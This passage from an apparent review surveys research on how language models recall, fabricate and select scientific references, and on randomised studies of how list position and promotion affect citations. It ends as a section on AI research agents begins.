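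Many reviews that used software to exclude records have not reported enough for readers to estimate how many studies they might have missed. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews that had excluded records automatically. Of these, 57 did not state their stopping rule, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations of excluding records this way. To make the estimate, readers need to know how many records nobody read and what a random sample of them contained.

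## Choosing references with language models

A systematic reviewer tries to include every relevant study, but someone writing an ordinary paper cites only some of them. A language model can help the writer by recalling references from its training, searching for papers, or choosing among papers it is given. Many tools combine these tasks, but each task has its own typical errors.

| What the model does | Typical errors |
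|---|---|
| Recalls references from memory | Invents papers, favours famous ones, doesn't know the newest ones |
| Searches for papers | Misses papers that the search engine ranks low or cannot access |
| Chooses among papers it is shown | Keeps passing over the same relevant papers, reacts to authors' names or journals |

### References from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) hid the in-text references in 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill the gaps. The papers had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists. The papers it suggested had more citations than those originally cited. The difference remained after the team controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors, and journal or conference. GPT-4o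 and Claude 3.5 gave similar results, although their training data included the 166 papers.

The same group ran a larger test across many fields in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025). They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as the paper contained, 274,951 in total. Only about 43% of the suggestions matched a real publication, though the strict matching rule probably missed some. About 90% of those that matched were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

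Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's suggestions that matched real papers with the same number of each paper's most cited references, and the suggestions still had more citations. They made this comparison because GPT-4o may just reproduce the titles of famous papers more accurately. If it produced references to famous and obscure papers equally often but garbled the obscure titles, only the famous ones would count as real. They conclude that models strengthen the Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognised work to gain further recognition.

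The evidence that models prefer recent papers is weaker. GPT-4o's suggestions were more recent overall than the authors' references, but only because the invented ones had recent dates. The real ones had the same median publication year as the authors' references, but shorter titles and fewer authors, usually one to three instead of two to six. The team expected this because a long title or author list is harder to learn and reproduce without a mistake. By an embedding measure, GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close to each paper's subject as the references its authors had chosen.

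Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o also favour highly cited work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed 63,944 sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers at language-technology conferences in 2025 and had six models write replacements. GPT-5.1 chose papers with up to 3.6 times as many citations as those originally cited. The gap was largest in sentences that endorsed the cited work. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models and found the strongest preference in two small GPT-5 models, whose median real reference had more than 1,000 citations. The preference was weakest in the two models that invented the most references. A model can avoid inventing papers by suggesting only famous ones, so a low rate of invention does not mean its choices are balanced.

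The models in Liu and colleagues' study also cited less critically than human authors did. About 19% of the human authors' citations disagreed with the cited work or presented it as a competitor, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. GPT-5.1 turned 29% of the human authors' critical citations into supportive ones. But the models received only the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, and the sentences just before and after the gap. A person with so little information might also have missed the disagreement.

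In one respect the models were less biased than the authors. Where the team could trace who had worked with whom, authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, while the models cited those people less than 2% of the time.

### Invented references

A fabricated reference cites a paper that does not exist, often combining real authors or journals with a made-up title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for such references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some genuine references match no database entry because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into use.

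By this method, the papers in these four collections contained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. That August, fabricated references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Peer review removed few of them. When preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85% of those references remained.

Fabricated references can also credit real people. Existing scientists whose names appeared as authors in fabricated arXiv references had 58% more citations than scientists credited in comparable real references.

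Estimates of how many papers contain fabricated references differ widely. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference had risen by 2 percentage points (one paper in 50) to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

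Differences in method could explain much of this gap. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a rate of 17% in surveys of language-model research. Reading the reference lists of 50 such surveys from their source files gave a rate of about 0.14%, because most of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying references. Both large audits still show that the problem is growing quickly. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) also report rapid growth in *HalluCitation Matters*. They found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.

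### Choosing among thirty papers

Models invent few references when they choose from a list of real papers, but they may still keep choosing the same ones. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* with 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic. The team kept the real titles and abstracts but invented author names, assigned publication years at random, and hid citation counts and the names of journals and conferences.

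For each task, the team drew 30 of the 120 papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or a position piece that cited at most ten of them. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each did 120 tasks, so each model saw each paper about 30 times. The limit forced the models to choose. In trials without it, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from chance.

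As a null comparison, a computer picked papers at random for every task, choosing as many as the model had cited from the same 30. Some papers still got more citations than others by luck, so the twelve most cited papers received 15.6% of the citations instead of the 10% they would get from an even split. With the language models, the top twelve received between 23.3% and 30.2%. The table shows six of the eleven models.

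| Who chose | Citations going to the top twelve papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Indifferent choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The papers that were never cited are the clearest sign of a preference. A chooser who picks ten of 30 papers at random leaves out any particular paper two-thirds of the time. The chance of leaving out the same paper 30 times in a row is

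(2/3)³⁰ ≈ 0.000005

or about one in 190,000. Across 120 papers, the expected number without a citation is 0.0006. Some papers came up fewer than 30 times, which raises that number about sixfold, but it is still far below one. Every model ignored at least two papers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored 20.

### A preference that models share

To compare the models, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how often each model cited each paper when it was available, then subtracted the rate expected if the model chose at random. If a paper was available to a model 30 times and the model cited it 18 times, its preference for that paper is 0.60 − 0.33, or +0.27. The 120 values for one model make up its preference map.

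The maps were very similar. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for random noise. Corrected correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. Across the tasks, 19% of the available papers were not chosen by any of the eleven models.

Using models from several companies therefore helps less than one might expect. Each map has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging over many models cancels out the individual parts but leaves the shared part. Suppose that L models have equally strong preferences and that any two of their maps have a correlation of r. The excess, meaning how much more their reference lists overlap than randomly chosen lists would, is then roughly this fraction of a single model's excess:

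remaining excess = 1/L + (1 − 1/L) × r

With eleven models and a correlation of 0.71, the formula gives 74%. The team measured 72% when every model contributed equally. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring the excess below 71%.

The team also searched for the best possible mixture, which used only the three models with the weakest preferences and left about 55% of the average model's excess. The best single model left 60%, so most of the improvement came from choosing a less selective model and little came from combining different ones.

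### Does the shared preference reflect quality?

The models may agree because some papers belong in a short review more than others. They favoured papers about core methods and theory over applied work, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among those they chose least often. This is defensible for a general review of knowledge distillation, since a good human reviewer would not choose at random either.

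To test this explanation, the team gave eight experts 53 of the same 120 tasks. The top twelve papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, almost exactly the 18.7% expected on this smaller set if the experts had no preference among the papers. On the same tasks, the models' figures ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only had to select papers, while the models also had to write, but the models' choices were about as concentrated when they only selected. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that reading the abstracts competently does not by itself produce the models' preference.

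This conclusion depends heavily on one person, who completed 41 of the 53 tasks. The results were similar without that expert, but the remaining 12 tasks are too few to draw much from. A bigger problem is that the experts' choices looked random in almost every way. They overlapped with the models' choices no more than chance would predict, and the papers that experts favoured in one half of the tasks were not the ones they favoured in the other half. The experts might have weighed each set of 30 papers afresh, or they might have skimmed the abstracts and picked ten with little thought. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these experts did not share the models' preference, but weak evidence that the preference is unrelated to quality. Having several experts repeat the same tasks would help show how carefully they chose, because careful readers should agree with their own earlier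 choices more often than chance would predict.

Another possibility is that the models recognised the papers and had learned in training which ones people cite. To test this, the team had the models rewrite all the titles and abstracts, then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini. In the four versions that best kept the meaning while changing the words, its preferences had correlations of at least 0.96 with the original ones. The preference therefore does not depend on exact wording, though a model could still recognise a paper from its ideas.

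A further experiment gives some support to the recognition explanation. Over eleven more rounds, the team added papers written by the models to the pool. Different models' preferences correlated at 0.68 for the real papers but only 0.20 for the machine-written ones. If the models shared a general sense of what a good abstract looks like, they should have agreed more about the machine-written papers, unless those papers differed little in quality. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where the preference comes from.

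As real papers became rarer in this experiment, the models cited each one more often when it appeared, rising from 33% of the time in the first round to 63% in the last. But so few real papers were left in each set of 30 that their share of all citations fell to 15.6%.

The study covers one subject and doesn't show which suggestions an author would keep. Still, a shared preference matters even if it is sensible. A paper slightly less central than ten others might be cited only a little less often if many people with different tastes choose the references, but it may never be cited if they all rely on models with the same preference.

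### Authors' names

In the citation experiment, about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences came from titles and abstracts, and around 5% came from the invented surnames and years, mostly the surnames.

*Who Gets Cited?* (Jiangen He, 2026) tested whether the gender of authors' names affects which references language models choose. The experiment used 660 papers from 22 fields and replaced the author names in their references with invented ones, either all male or all female. Four models then chose the ten most relevant references from lists of 20, 30 or 48. Every reference appeared under both male and female names, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

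GPT-4o favoured men whenever the list was unbalanced. It was about 9% more likely to choose a paper by men when men were the minority than a paper by women when women were the minority. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku favoured whichever gender was more common on the list, by about 3% to 6%. None of the models showed a detectable bias when the list was evenly split, so GPT-4o did not simply prefer male names. These differences are small for any one paper, and the models date from around 2024. But lists of references in male-dominated fields usually contain more papers by men, so both kinds of bias favour men in those fields.

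### Do papers written with AI cite differently?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints up to June 2024, comparing authors' references before and after their first abstract that showed signs of AI writing. Afterwards, authors were 12% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four months younger and slightly less cited. The study found no sign of the shift towards famous work that should appear if authors accepted models' suggestions without much thought.

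The same team studied what happened when Microsoft added an AI chat tool to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Compared with readers who came from Google, readers who reached arXiv through Bing began to open newer and less cited papers. This does not contradict the experiments on memory, because Bing's tool searched the web.

Zhao and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found the opposite in papers with unmatched references. The genuine references in these papers were more often to prominent authors than those in similar papers from the same month and field. The people who wrote these papers had usually published less than their peers, so the difference may come from AI suggestions or from inexperienced authors citing the names they know. Both results could be right if careful authors use AI to search more widely and careless ones copy what it suggests.

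Results from other 2026 field studies are also mixed. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 69,209 papers on health informatics. Those with AI-assisted abstracts had more references, on a wider range of topics. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) covers about two million biomedical articles. Authors whose text looked more like AI writing cited a broader mix of fields, but this association shrank by almost two-thirds between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so the early figures mostly reflect an ordinary writing style that resembles a model's.

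Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* that reference lists were already getting longer before language models arrived. In the 2.5 million papers they studied, the growth seems to have levelled off in computer science and physics but sped up in the health and life sciences. They suggest that biomedical researchers have recently begun to use language models for literature reviews, but they did not test this.

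Most of these studies identify AI use from the prose, which does not show whether a model helped choose the references. They count a researcher who uses a model only to correct English, but miss one who asks it for references and writes without it. To find out how models affect reference lists, researchers would need records of which references the model suggested and which the author kept.

### What reduces the errors

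Software can catch many invented references by looking each one up, but a crude check also flags many real ones. In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, the first search of two large databases failed to match 4.9% of references, over ten times the estimated rate of fabrication on arXiv, so a tool that stopped there would mostly flag real papers. The team needed further cleaning and a search of Google Scholar to reduce the number of unmatched references. Even a perfect check would not affect a model's preference for certain papers, since those papers are real.

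Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's citations were about as uncritical with web search as without it.

Telling models to avoid bias has also had limited success. Jiangen He told GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet not to favour men or the majority gender, and the bias fell only slightly. When women were in the majority, the instruction made the models favour them more. Hiding authors' names more reliably stops a model from reacting to them, but the names can be useful for choosing references. Hiding them also would not remove the preference that Alemohammad and colleagues found, which came mainly from titles and abstracts.

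Asking for a longer list may be the most practical remedy. In the trials without a ten-reference limit, the models cited most of the papers they were given, so they showed no detectable preference. An author could ask for 25 candidates and choose ten after reading the abstracts. This would take more of the author's time, and none of these studies tested whether the final reference list would be broader.

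## Testing whether machine sorting changes what gets cited

Search engines and language models tend to favour papers that already have many citations. If this brings them more citations, a small early lead could grow for years. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. The effect is hard to distinguish from a harmless pattern in which good papers are cited both early and late because they are good.

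### From ranking to citation and back

Software strengthens the Matthew effect only if every link in a chain holds.

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A system changes exposure | Records of which papers it showed, and in what position |
| Exposure changes reading | Clicks or downloads when chance decides a paper's position |
| Reading changes citation | Several years of citations to papers that gained readers by chance |
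| Citations change the next ranking | A paper's rank before and after its citation count changes, with all else equal |

Beel and Gipp tested the last link in 2010, when they moved papers up in Google Scholar by manipulating their citation counts. The middle two links are harder to test because good papers tend to both rank high and get cited.

A correlation between rank and citation can therefore greatly overstate the effect of rank. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web. It cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list of five results, and 43% of those that first appeared in fifth place. The researchers then replayed the searches after swapping the positions of two pages that supported the same fact. Being the higher of the two raised a page's chance of citation by about 8 percentage points in the main test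 and not at all in a second one. A swap often moves a page by fewer than four places, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 42-point gap between first and fifth place. But much of that gap probably arose because the search engine put better pages first.

Authors can also tell which of their papers are good. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that the papers authors ranked highest among their own conference submissions later received more citations, even compared with papers that had similar review scores. Anything authors do mainly for their best work will therefore correlate with citations, whether or not it causes them. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (2021) describes an astronomy study in which free online papers were cited more because they were available sooner and because authors posted their best work. The study detected no effect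 from free access itself.

### Two equal papers

A simple model shows when a loop of this kind gets out of control. Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, have a and b citations, and the next citation goes to A with probability

P(A) = aᵍ / (aᵍ + bᵍ)

The power g measures how strongly existing citations attract new ones. If A has 20 citations and B has 10, A's share is 67%, and its chance of getting the next citation depends on g:

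| g | A's chance of the next citation | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | Shares approach 50% each |
| 1 | 67% | Shares settle at a random split |
| 2 | 80% | One paper gets all later citations |

When g is below 1, A's chance is lower than its current share, so its share tends to fall towards a half, but A can still stay ahead in absolute numbers. Oliveira and Spencer, in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, describe a proof that when g is between 0.5 and 1, one paper eventually takes the lead for good, even though the shares become equal.

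When g is 1, the shares have no tendency to move in either direction, and early luck persists. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) explains that the final share follows a beta distribution. If each paper starts with one citation, every split is equally likely, so 90–10 is as likely as 50–50. If each starts with ten, A's final share is between 29% and 71% about 95% of the time.

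When g is above 1, one paper eventually gets every new citation, and which one depends on chance. Oliveira proves in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that a paper with a clear lead once the citation counts are large will very probably keep it. The losing paper may still collect many citations before it stops getting new ones.

Real papers are not equally good, and they don't get equal exposure. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) adds both factors to the model. If one paper is always m times as likely to be chosen as another with the same number of citations, and g is below 1, the ratio of their citations approaches

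m^(1/(1 − g))

A 10% advantage leads to 21% more citations when g is 0.5, and to 2.6 times as many when g is 0.9. The formula is the same whether the advantage comes from quality or from a permanently better position in the results, so a search engine could create a large gap between equal papers even without a runaway loop.

Researchers have tried to measure g from citation records. Golosovsky and Solomon (2013), in *The transition towards immortality*, followed 40,195 physics papers published in 1984 and found that g rose from 1.0 to 1.28 as the papers aged. Earlier studies had put it between 0.9 and 1.05. In the simple model, a value of 1.28 means that one paper would eventually receive nearly all new citations, but that model ignores fading interest in old papers. Golosovsky and Solomon estimated that, among papers with the same number of citations, the rate of attracting new ones fell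 about twentyfold between a paper's second and tenth years. In a related model where papers differ in appeal, *Time-invariant degree growth in preferential attachment network models* (2020) proves that such ageing prevents any one paper from receiving nearly all the citations.

A bigger problem is that a high g doesn't prove that citations cause more citations. Suppose half the papers in a field attract one citation a year, the other half attract ten, and nobody looks at citation counts. After five years the two groups have about 5 and 50 citations, and in the sixth year they gain 1 and 10. New citations are proportional to old ones, so g appears to be 1 even though there is no loop. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, shows that lasting differences between papers and a true loop produce the same growth equation under very general conditions.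 He also points out that a pure loop would give papers of the same age similar citation histories, while real histories diverge widely. Differences between papers therefore probably explain a good part of why highly cited papers gain more citations.

### Running history eight times

We see only one history of each paper, so nobody can tell whether a successful paper was good or lucky. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by creating several histories for the same 48 unknown songs. They randomly assigned 14,341 visitors to a music website to different groups. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, starting from zero.

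Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the group without counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

In a first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions. In a second, the most downloaded songs came first, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Ranking by popularity therefore seems to strengthen the loop, although the second layout may also have made the download counts more noticeable. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later experiments that tried to separate the effect of a song's position from that of the counts. One found that position contributed more to unpredictability than the counts did. Another,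 run in a laboratory, found no effect of the counts. If the same is true of papers, hiding citation counts from readers would do little as long as the search engine still used them for ranking.

Salganik and Watts also tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they showed some of their 12,207 participants a reversed popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs looked like hits. Most songs that looked popular became more popular, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

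Scientific citation may be less prone to such loops, because a citation has to fit an argument and get past reviewers, whereas people can download a song without committing to anything. The experiment shows that a loop can produce winners by luck, but measuring how strong the loop is in science requires data on papers.

### A place on the list for one day

A paper's position on arXiv's daily list of new papers lasts one day and leaves no visible trace afterwards. Even so, Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astrophysics papers at or near the top of the list later had many more citations than those further down.

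arXiv lists papers roughly in the order they arrive, so an author who submits just after the daily deadline gets a high place on the next list. Readers may notice papers near the top more, but authors may also aim for the top with their best work. Submissions spiked in the ten minutes after the deadline.

Dietrich (2008) used submission times to separate the effect of visibility from that of self-selection. Among papers in the first three places, those that arrived within five minutes of the deadline averaged 34.4 citations. Those that arrived more than 90 minutes after it, and so probably reached the top by luck, averaged 26.2. Papers in places 26 to 30 averaged 22.0. By these figures, visibility accounts for about a third of the gap between the first and last groups, and self-selection accounts for the rest.

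Haque and Ginsparg (2009) repeated the analysis because Dietrich's method had left out at least three-quarters of the papers listed first. They compared medians, which a few famous papers cannot distort, and added two areas of particle physics. The table shows how much better papers listed first did than papers lower on the list. The citation figures cover papers from 2002 to 2004, and the download figures also include papers up to March 2007.

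| arXiv list | Citations, all papers in first place | Citations, first place by luck | Early downloads, first place by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | +83% | +44% | +53% |
| Particle physics, formal theory | +50% | +38% | +44% |
| Particle physics, closer to experiment | +100% | +71% | +46% |

Papers that reached first place by luck were not quite a random sample. A paper submitted late could still be listed first because few people submitted that day or because arXiv had moved an earlier paper, but submission time also depends on where the author lives. In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) checked whether location affected the results for the two areas of particle physics. Papers from Asia had fewer citations overall and often landed in the middle of the list, but leaving them out did not change the median for the middle. They also found that papers at the end of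 the list gained readers and citations, perhaps because people pay more attention when they see the end coming.

The best evidence comes from economics. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, sends a weekly email listing its new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. Until 2015, the order depended on when staff finished the paperwork, which authors could not predict. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper listed first got 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than expected if order didn't matter. A paper's position had almost no relation to its authors' record, and the result held after controlling for that record and the day of submission. Being listed second had no clear effect on citations.

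*Mitigating Skewed Bidding for Conference Paper Assignment* (2023) found in a controlled experiment that people choosing papers to review picked those near the top of the list more often, whether or not the papers were relevant.

These studies support the second and third links in the chain, from exposure to reading and from reading to citation. They give less clear evidence on whether an early advantage grows by itself. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that a few extra early citations may lead to more readers and more citations. If that loop were strong, the percentage gain in citations should usually exceed the gain in downloads. It did on only one of the three arXiv lists, and not in the NBER email. This is only weak evidence against a strong loop, because some of the extra downloads may have come from people who would never cite the paper, and both studies measured downloads and citations on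 partly different sets of papers. Comparing the gap year by year would be a better test.

The same two explanations are hard to separate in newer data on arXiv's lists. Sharma and Desai (2026) studied 37,173 astronomy papers from six journals and found that those submitted to arXiv at the weekend had median citations 12% to 26% lower than the rest. Weekend papers all appear in Monday's longer list, where each may get less attention, but people who submit at weekends may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and Desai propose comparing weekend papers with those submitted late on Friday, which appear in the same list, but they have not yet done so.

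### Trials that promote papers at random

Thompson and Hanley (2018), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, used a randomised trial to study a different kind of exposure. They commissioned articles on scientific subjects that Wikipedia did not yet cover, published a random half and held back the rest. Later journal articles resembled the published Wikipedia articles more than the unpublished ones. Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 300 words in related journal articles. This is good evidence that exposure changes what scientists write, but less direct evidence about citations, because a scientist can pick up an idea from Wikipedia without citing the paper it came from.

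Trials on Twitter, now X, disagree about whether promoting papers there increases citations. Luc and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, randomly chose half of 112 papers on heart and chest surgery to promote. After a year, the promoted papers had gained an average of 3.1 citations, more than four times the others' average of 0.7. This effect is far larger than that of first place in the NBER email. Phil Davis, who studies scientific publishing, reanalysed the trial and found no benefit.

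Branch and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, ran a larger and longer trial. Scientists with many followers tweeted 110 randomly chosen papers, each compared with four untweeted papers from the same journal and month. Downloads of the tweeted papers immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the comparison papers. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The result rules out an effect as large as the one Luc and colleagues reported, but not a modest one.

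Haque and Ginsparg describe a similar result from a randomised trial of free access, which Davis and colleagues published in 2008. Davis's team made randomly chosen articles in 11 journals free to read. After a year, these articles had more downloads but no more citations. The extra readers may have been students, doctors or members of the public, while most scientists who might cite the articles already had access through a library.

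This could also explain why a paper's position on a specialist list affects its citations more than a tweet does. The arXiv and NBER lists show new papers to many of the people who will write the next ones on the same subject. A search engine reaches those people while they are looking for something to cite, so its effect could be even larger. Nobody seems to have measured that effect in a published trial.

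News coverage can also raise citations, if the right people see it. Haque and Ginsparg describe a study of research articles that a newspaper selected for coverage during a strike, when it was writing stories but could not distribute them. These articles did not get the rise in citations that followed normal coverage, so that rise must have come largely from the publicity rather than from the newspaper's choice of good articles.

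### Has online search concentrated citations?

*Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles to test whether citations became more concentrated as researchers moved from library shelves to online search. As more journal issues went online, authors cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that searching online leads researchers quickly to the prevailing opinion, while browsing in print had exposed them to less relevant work they sometimes used.

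Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) found the opposite in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. Citations became more dispersed by all three of their measures, which were the share of papers cited at least once within two or five years, the share of papers needed to account for 20%, 50% or 80% of citations, and an index that economists use to detect monopolies.

In *Rise of the Rest* (2014), Acharya, Verstak and colleagues at Google Scholar classed the ten most cited journals in each of 261 subjects as elite. The share of citations going to all other journals rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. The team credited online search, which makes an article in an obscure journal as easy to find as one in a famous journal. Google has an interest in this explanation, and the figures do not test it. The other journals' share of citations would also rise if they published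 a growing share of all papers.

More recent work again suggests that citations are becoming more concentrated, in this case among scientists. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, found that the most cited 1% of scientists received 14% of citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015.

These results can both be true because they measure different things. Suppose ten papers share 20 citations. At first, five papers have four each and five have none. Later, one has 11 and the other nine have one each.

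| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one citation | 50% | 100% |
| Papers needed for 80% of citations | 40% | 60% |
| Share going to the top paper | 20% | 55% |

The first two rows show dispersion, and the third shows concentration. Both may have happened across science as a whole, with fewer papers ignored completely and a larger share of citations going to the most successful scientists.

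Evans compared journals and fields by how much of their content had gone online, while Larivière and colleagues described the overall trend. Online access could have narrowed citation while longer reference lists, which leave fewer papers uncited, widened it by more. Most of the period Evans studied came before Google Scholar opened in late 2004, so his result concerns online access more than modern ranking.

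A field's growth alone may also concentrate citations. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that in larger fields, new citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited. They suggest that researchers facing too many new papers fall back on familiar ones. Software could weaken this tendency by helping people find new work, or strengthen it by ranking papers by citations. Researchers can't separate these effects by looking at trends in concentration alone.

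### Authors adapt, and systems learn from themselves

Authors adapt once they believe that ranking matters. Dietrich found that the share of astrophysics papers submitted within five minutes of arXiv's deadline rose from 2.9% in late 2002 to 4.6% in late 2005. Haque and Ginsparg found that early submitters also wrote longer abstracts, and that their papers had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted later. This made a high position a useful sign of quality and gave readers a good reason to start at the top.

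Authors can adapt their text too. Putting a common search term in the title helps readers as well as the author, but some tricks help only the author. Beel and Gipp showed in 2010 that Google Scholar would index invisible words added to a paper, so the paper appeared in unrelated searches.

Writing for AI systems may become the next version of this. When Selvam and Ghosh rewrote a web page with headings, short paragraphs and lists, GPT-5.4 cited it 0.5 more times per answer than a version in continuous prose, which averaged 2.7 citations. The rewriting did not clearly change whether the model cited the page at all, and the two versions also differed somewhat in wording. Structure may not have the same effect on research papers, but if it does, authors could gain credit without improving their research, though only until everyone does the same.

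A system's rankings can also become biased if it trains on clicks that those rankings produced, a cycle that Färber and colleagues describe. Suppose two papers are equally good, and readers click whichever is on top twice as often. After 300 clicks, the top paper has 200 and the other has 100. A system trained on raw clicks will score the top paper higher and keep it there. The top paper's share settles at two-thirds rather than 100%, because some readers still choose the second, but which paper ends up on top depends on early luck.

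Counting each click on the lower paper twice would restore the tie, but weighting clicks can't help a paper that the system never shows. Testing a new ranking method on old clicks has the same weakness, since papers that the old method didn't show will look irrelevant.

Language models could create a slower feedback loop. If authors accept the references that models tend to suggest, and developers train later models on the resulting papers, this could strengthen the shared selection patterns that Alemohammad and colleagues found in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* Nobody has yet shown this happening in published reference lists.

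### An experiment for search engines

An operator could find out how much its ranking matters by randomising a small part of it. In September 2015 the NBER began listing the papers in its email in a different random order for each subscriber, to avoid what its president called "inequities across working papers", as Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* reported.

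Some arXiv users have also asked for a random order, but Haque and Ginsparg note that readers may benefit when authors push their best papers to the top. Dietrich objects that a random order would only change which papers people overlook, since they would still have too many to read. He prefers lists sorted by each reader's interests.

Showing each reader the papers in a separate order is fair to authors, but it makes the effect on citations hard to measure. Every paper gets about the same total exposure, so there are no favoured papers to compare with the rest. To measure the effect, an operator would have to favour some papers across all readers for a while.

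The operator could start with pairs of papers on the same subject that its ranking scores almost equally. For each pair, it would choose at random which paper appears above the other for a year. Readers would lose little because the scores are so close. The operator would then compare the higher-placed and lower-placed papers by their clicks during that year and their citations over the next three or four years.

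The experiment would need many papers, because citation counts vary so much. For an 80% chance of detecting a given percentage increase, the number of papers needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / mean)² / (increase)²

In the NBER data, the standard deviation of citations was about twice the mean. With that much variation, detecting a 27% increase would take about 900 papers in each group, a 10% increase 6,400 and a 5% increase 25,600. The Twitter trial by Branch and colleagues had 550 papers altogether, so it could easily have missed a 10% increase. A large search engine covers enough papers to detect even a 5% increase, and comparing papers within pairs would reduce the number needed.

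The operator should also leave some pairs alternating between the two positions. Suppose each paper would normally get ten citations, and the favoured paper takes one citation from the other. The favoured paper then has 11 and the other has 9, a gap of 22%, although the favoured paper gained only 10%. The alternating pairs would show the normal level, and therefore whether higher exposure creates new citations or only moves them.

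A second coin toss could test what drives the feedback loop. The ranking would keep using citation counts from before the experiment for half of the pairs and update the counts as usual for the other half. If the gap between favoured and unfavoured papers kept growing only in the half with updated counts, the software would be causing the loop. If the gap grew equally in both halves, the loop would come from researchers citing what others have cited, and changing the ranking formula would not stop it.

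## AI research agents and the sorting of alignment research

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to search literature and carry out research steps with little supervision. Search rankings affect what it reads, as they do for people. But a person who misses a paper in a search may still hear about it from a colleague, while an agent has only its search results and what it learned in training. If it wrongly concludes that an idea is new, it may repeat old work and then claim credit for it in a paper.

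### How an agent decides that an idea is new

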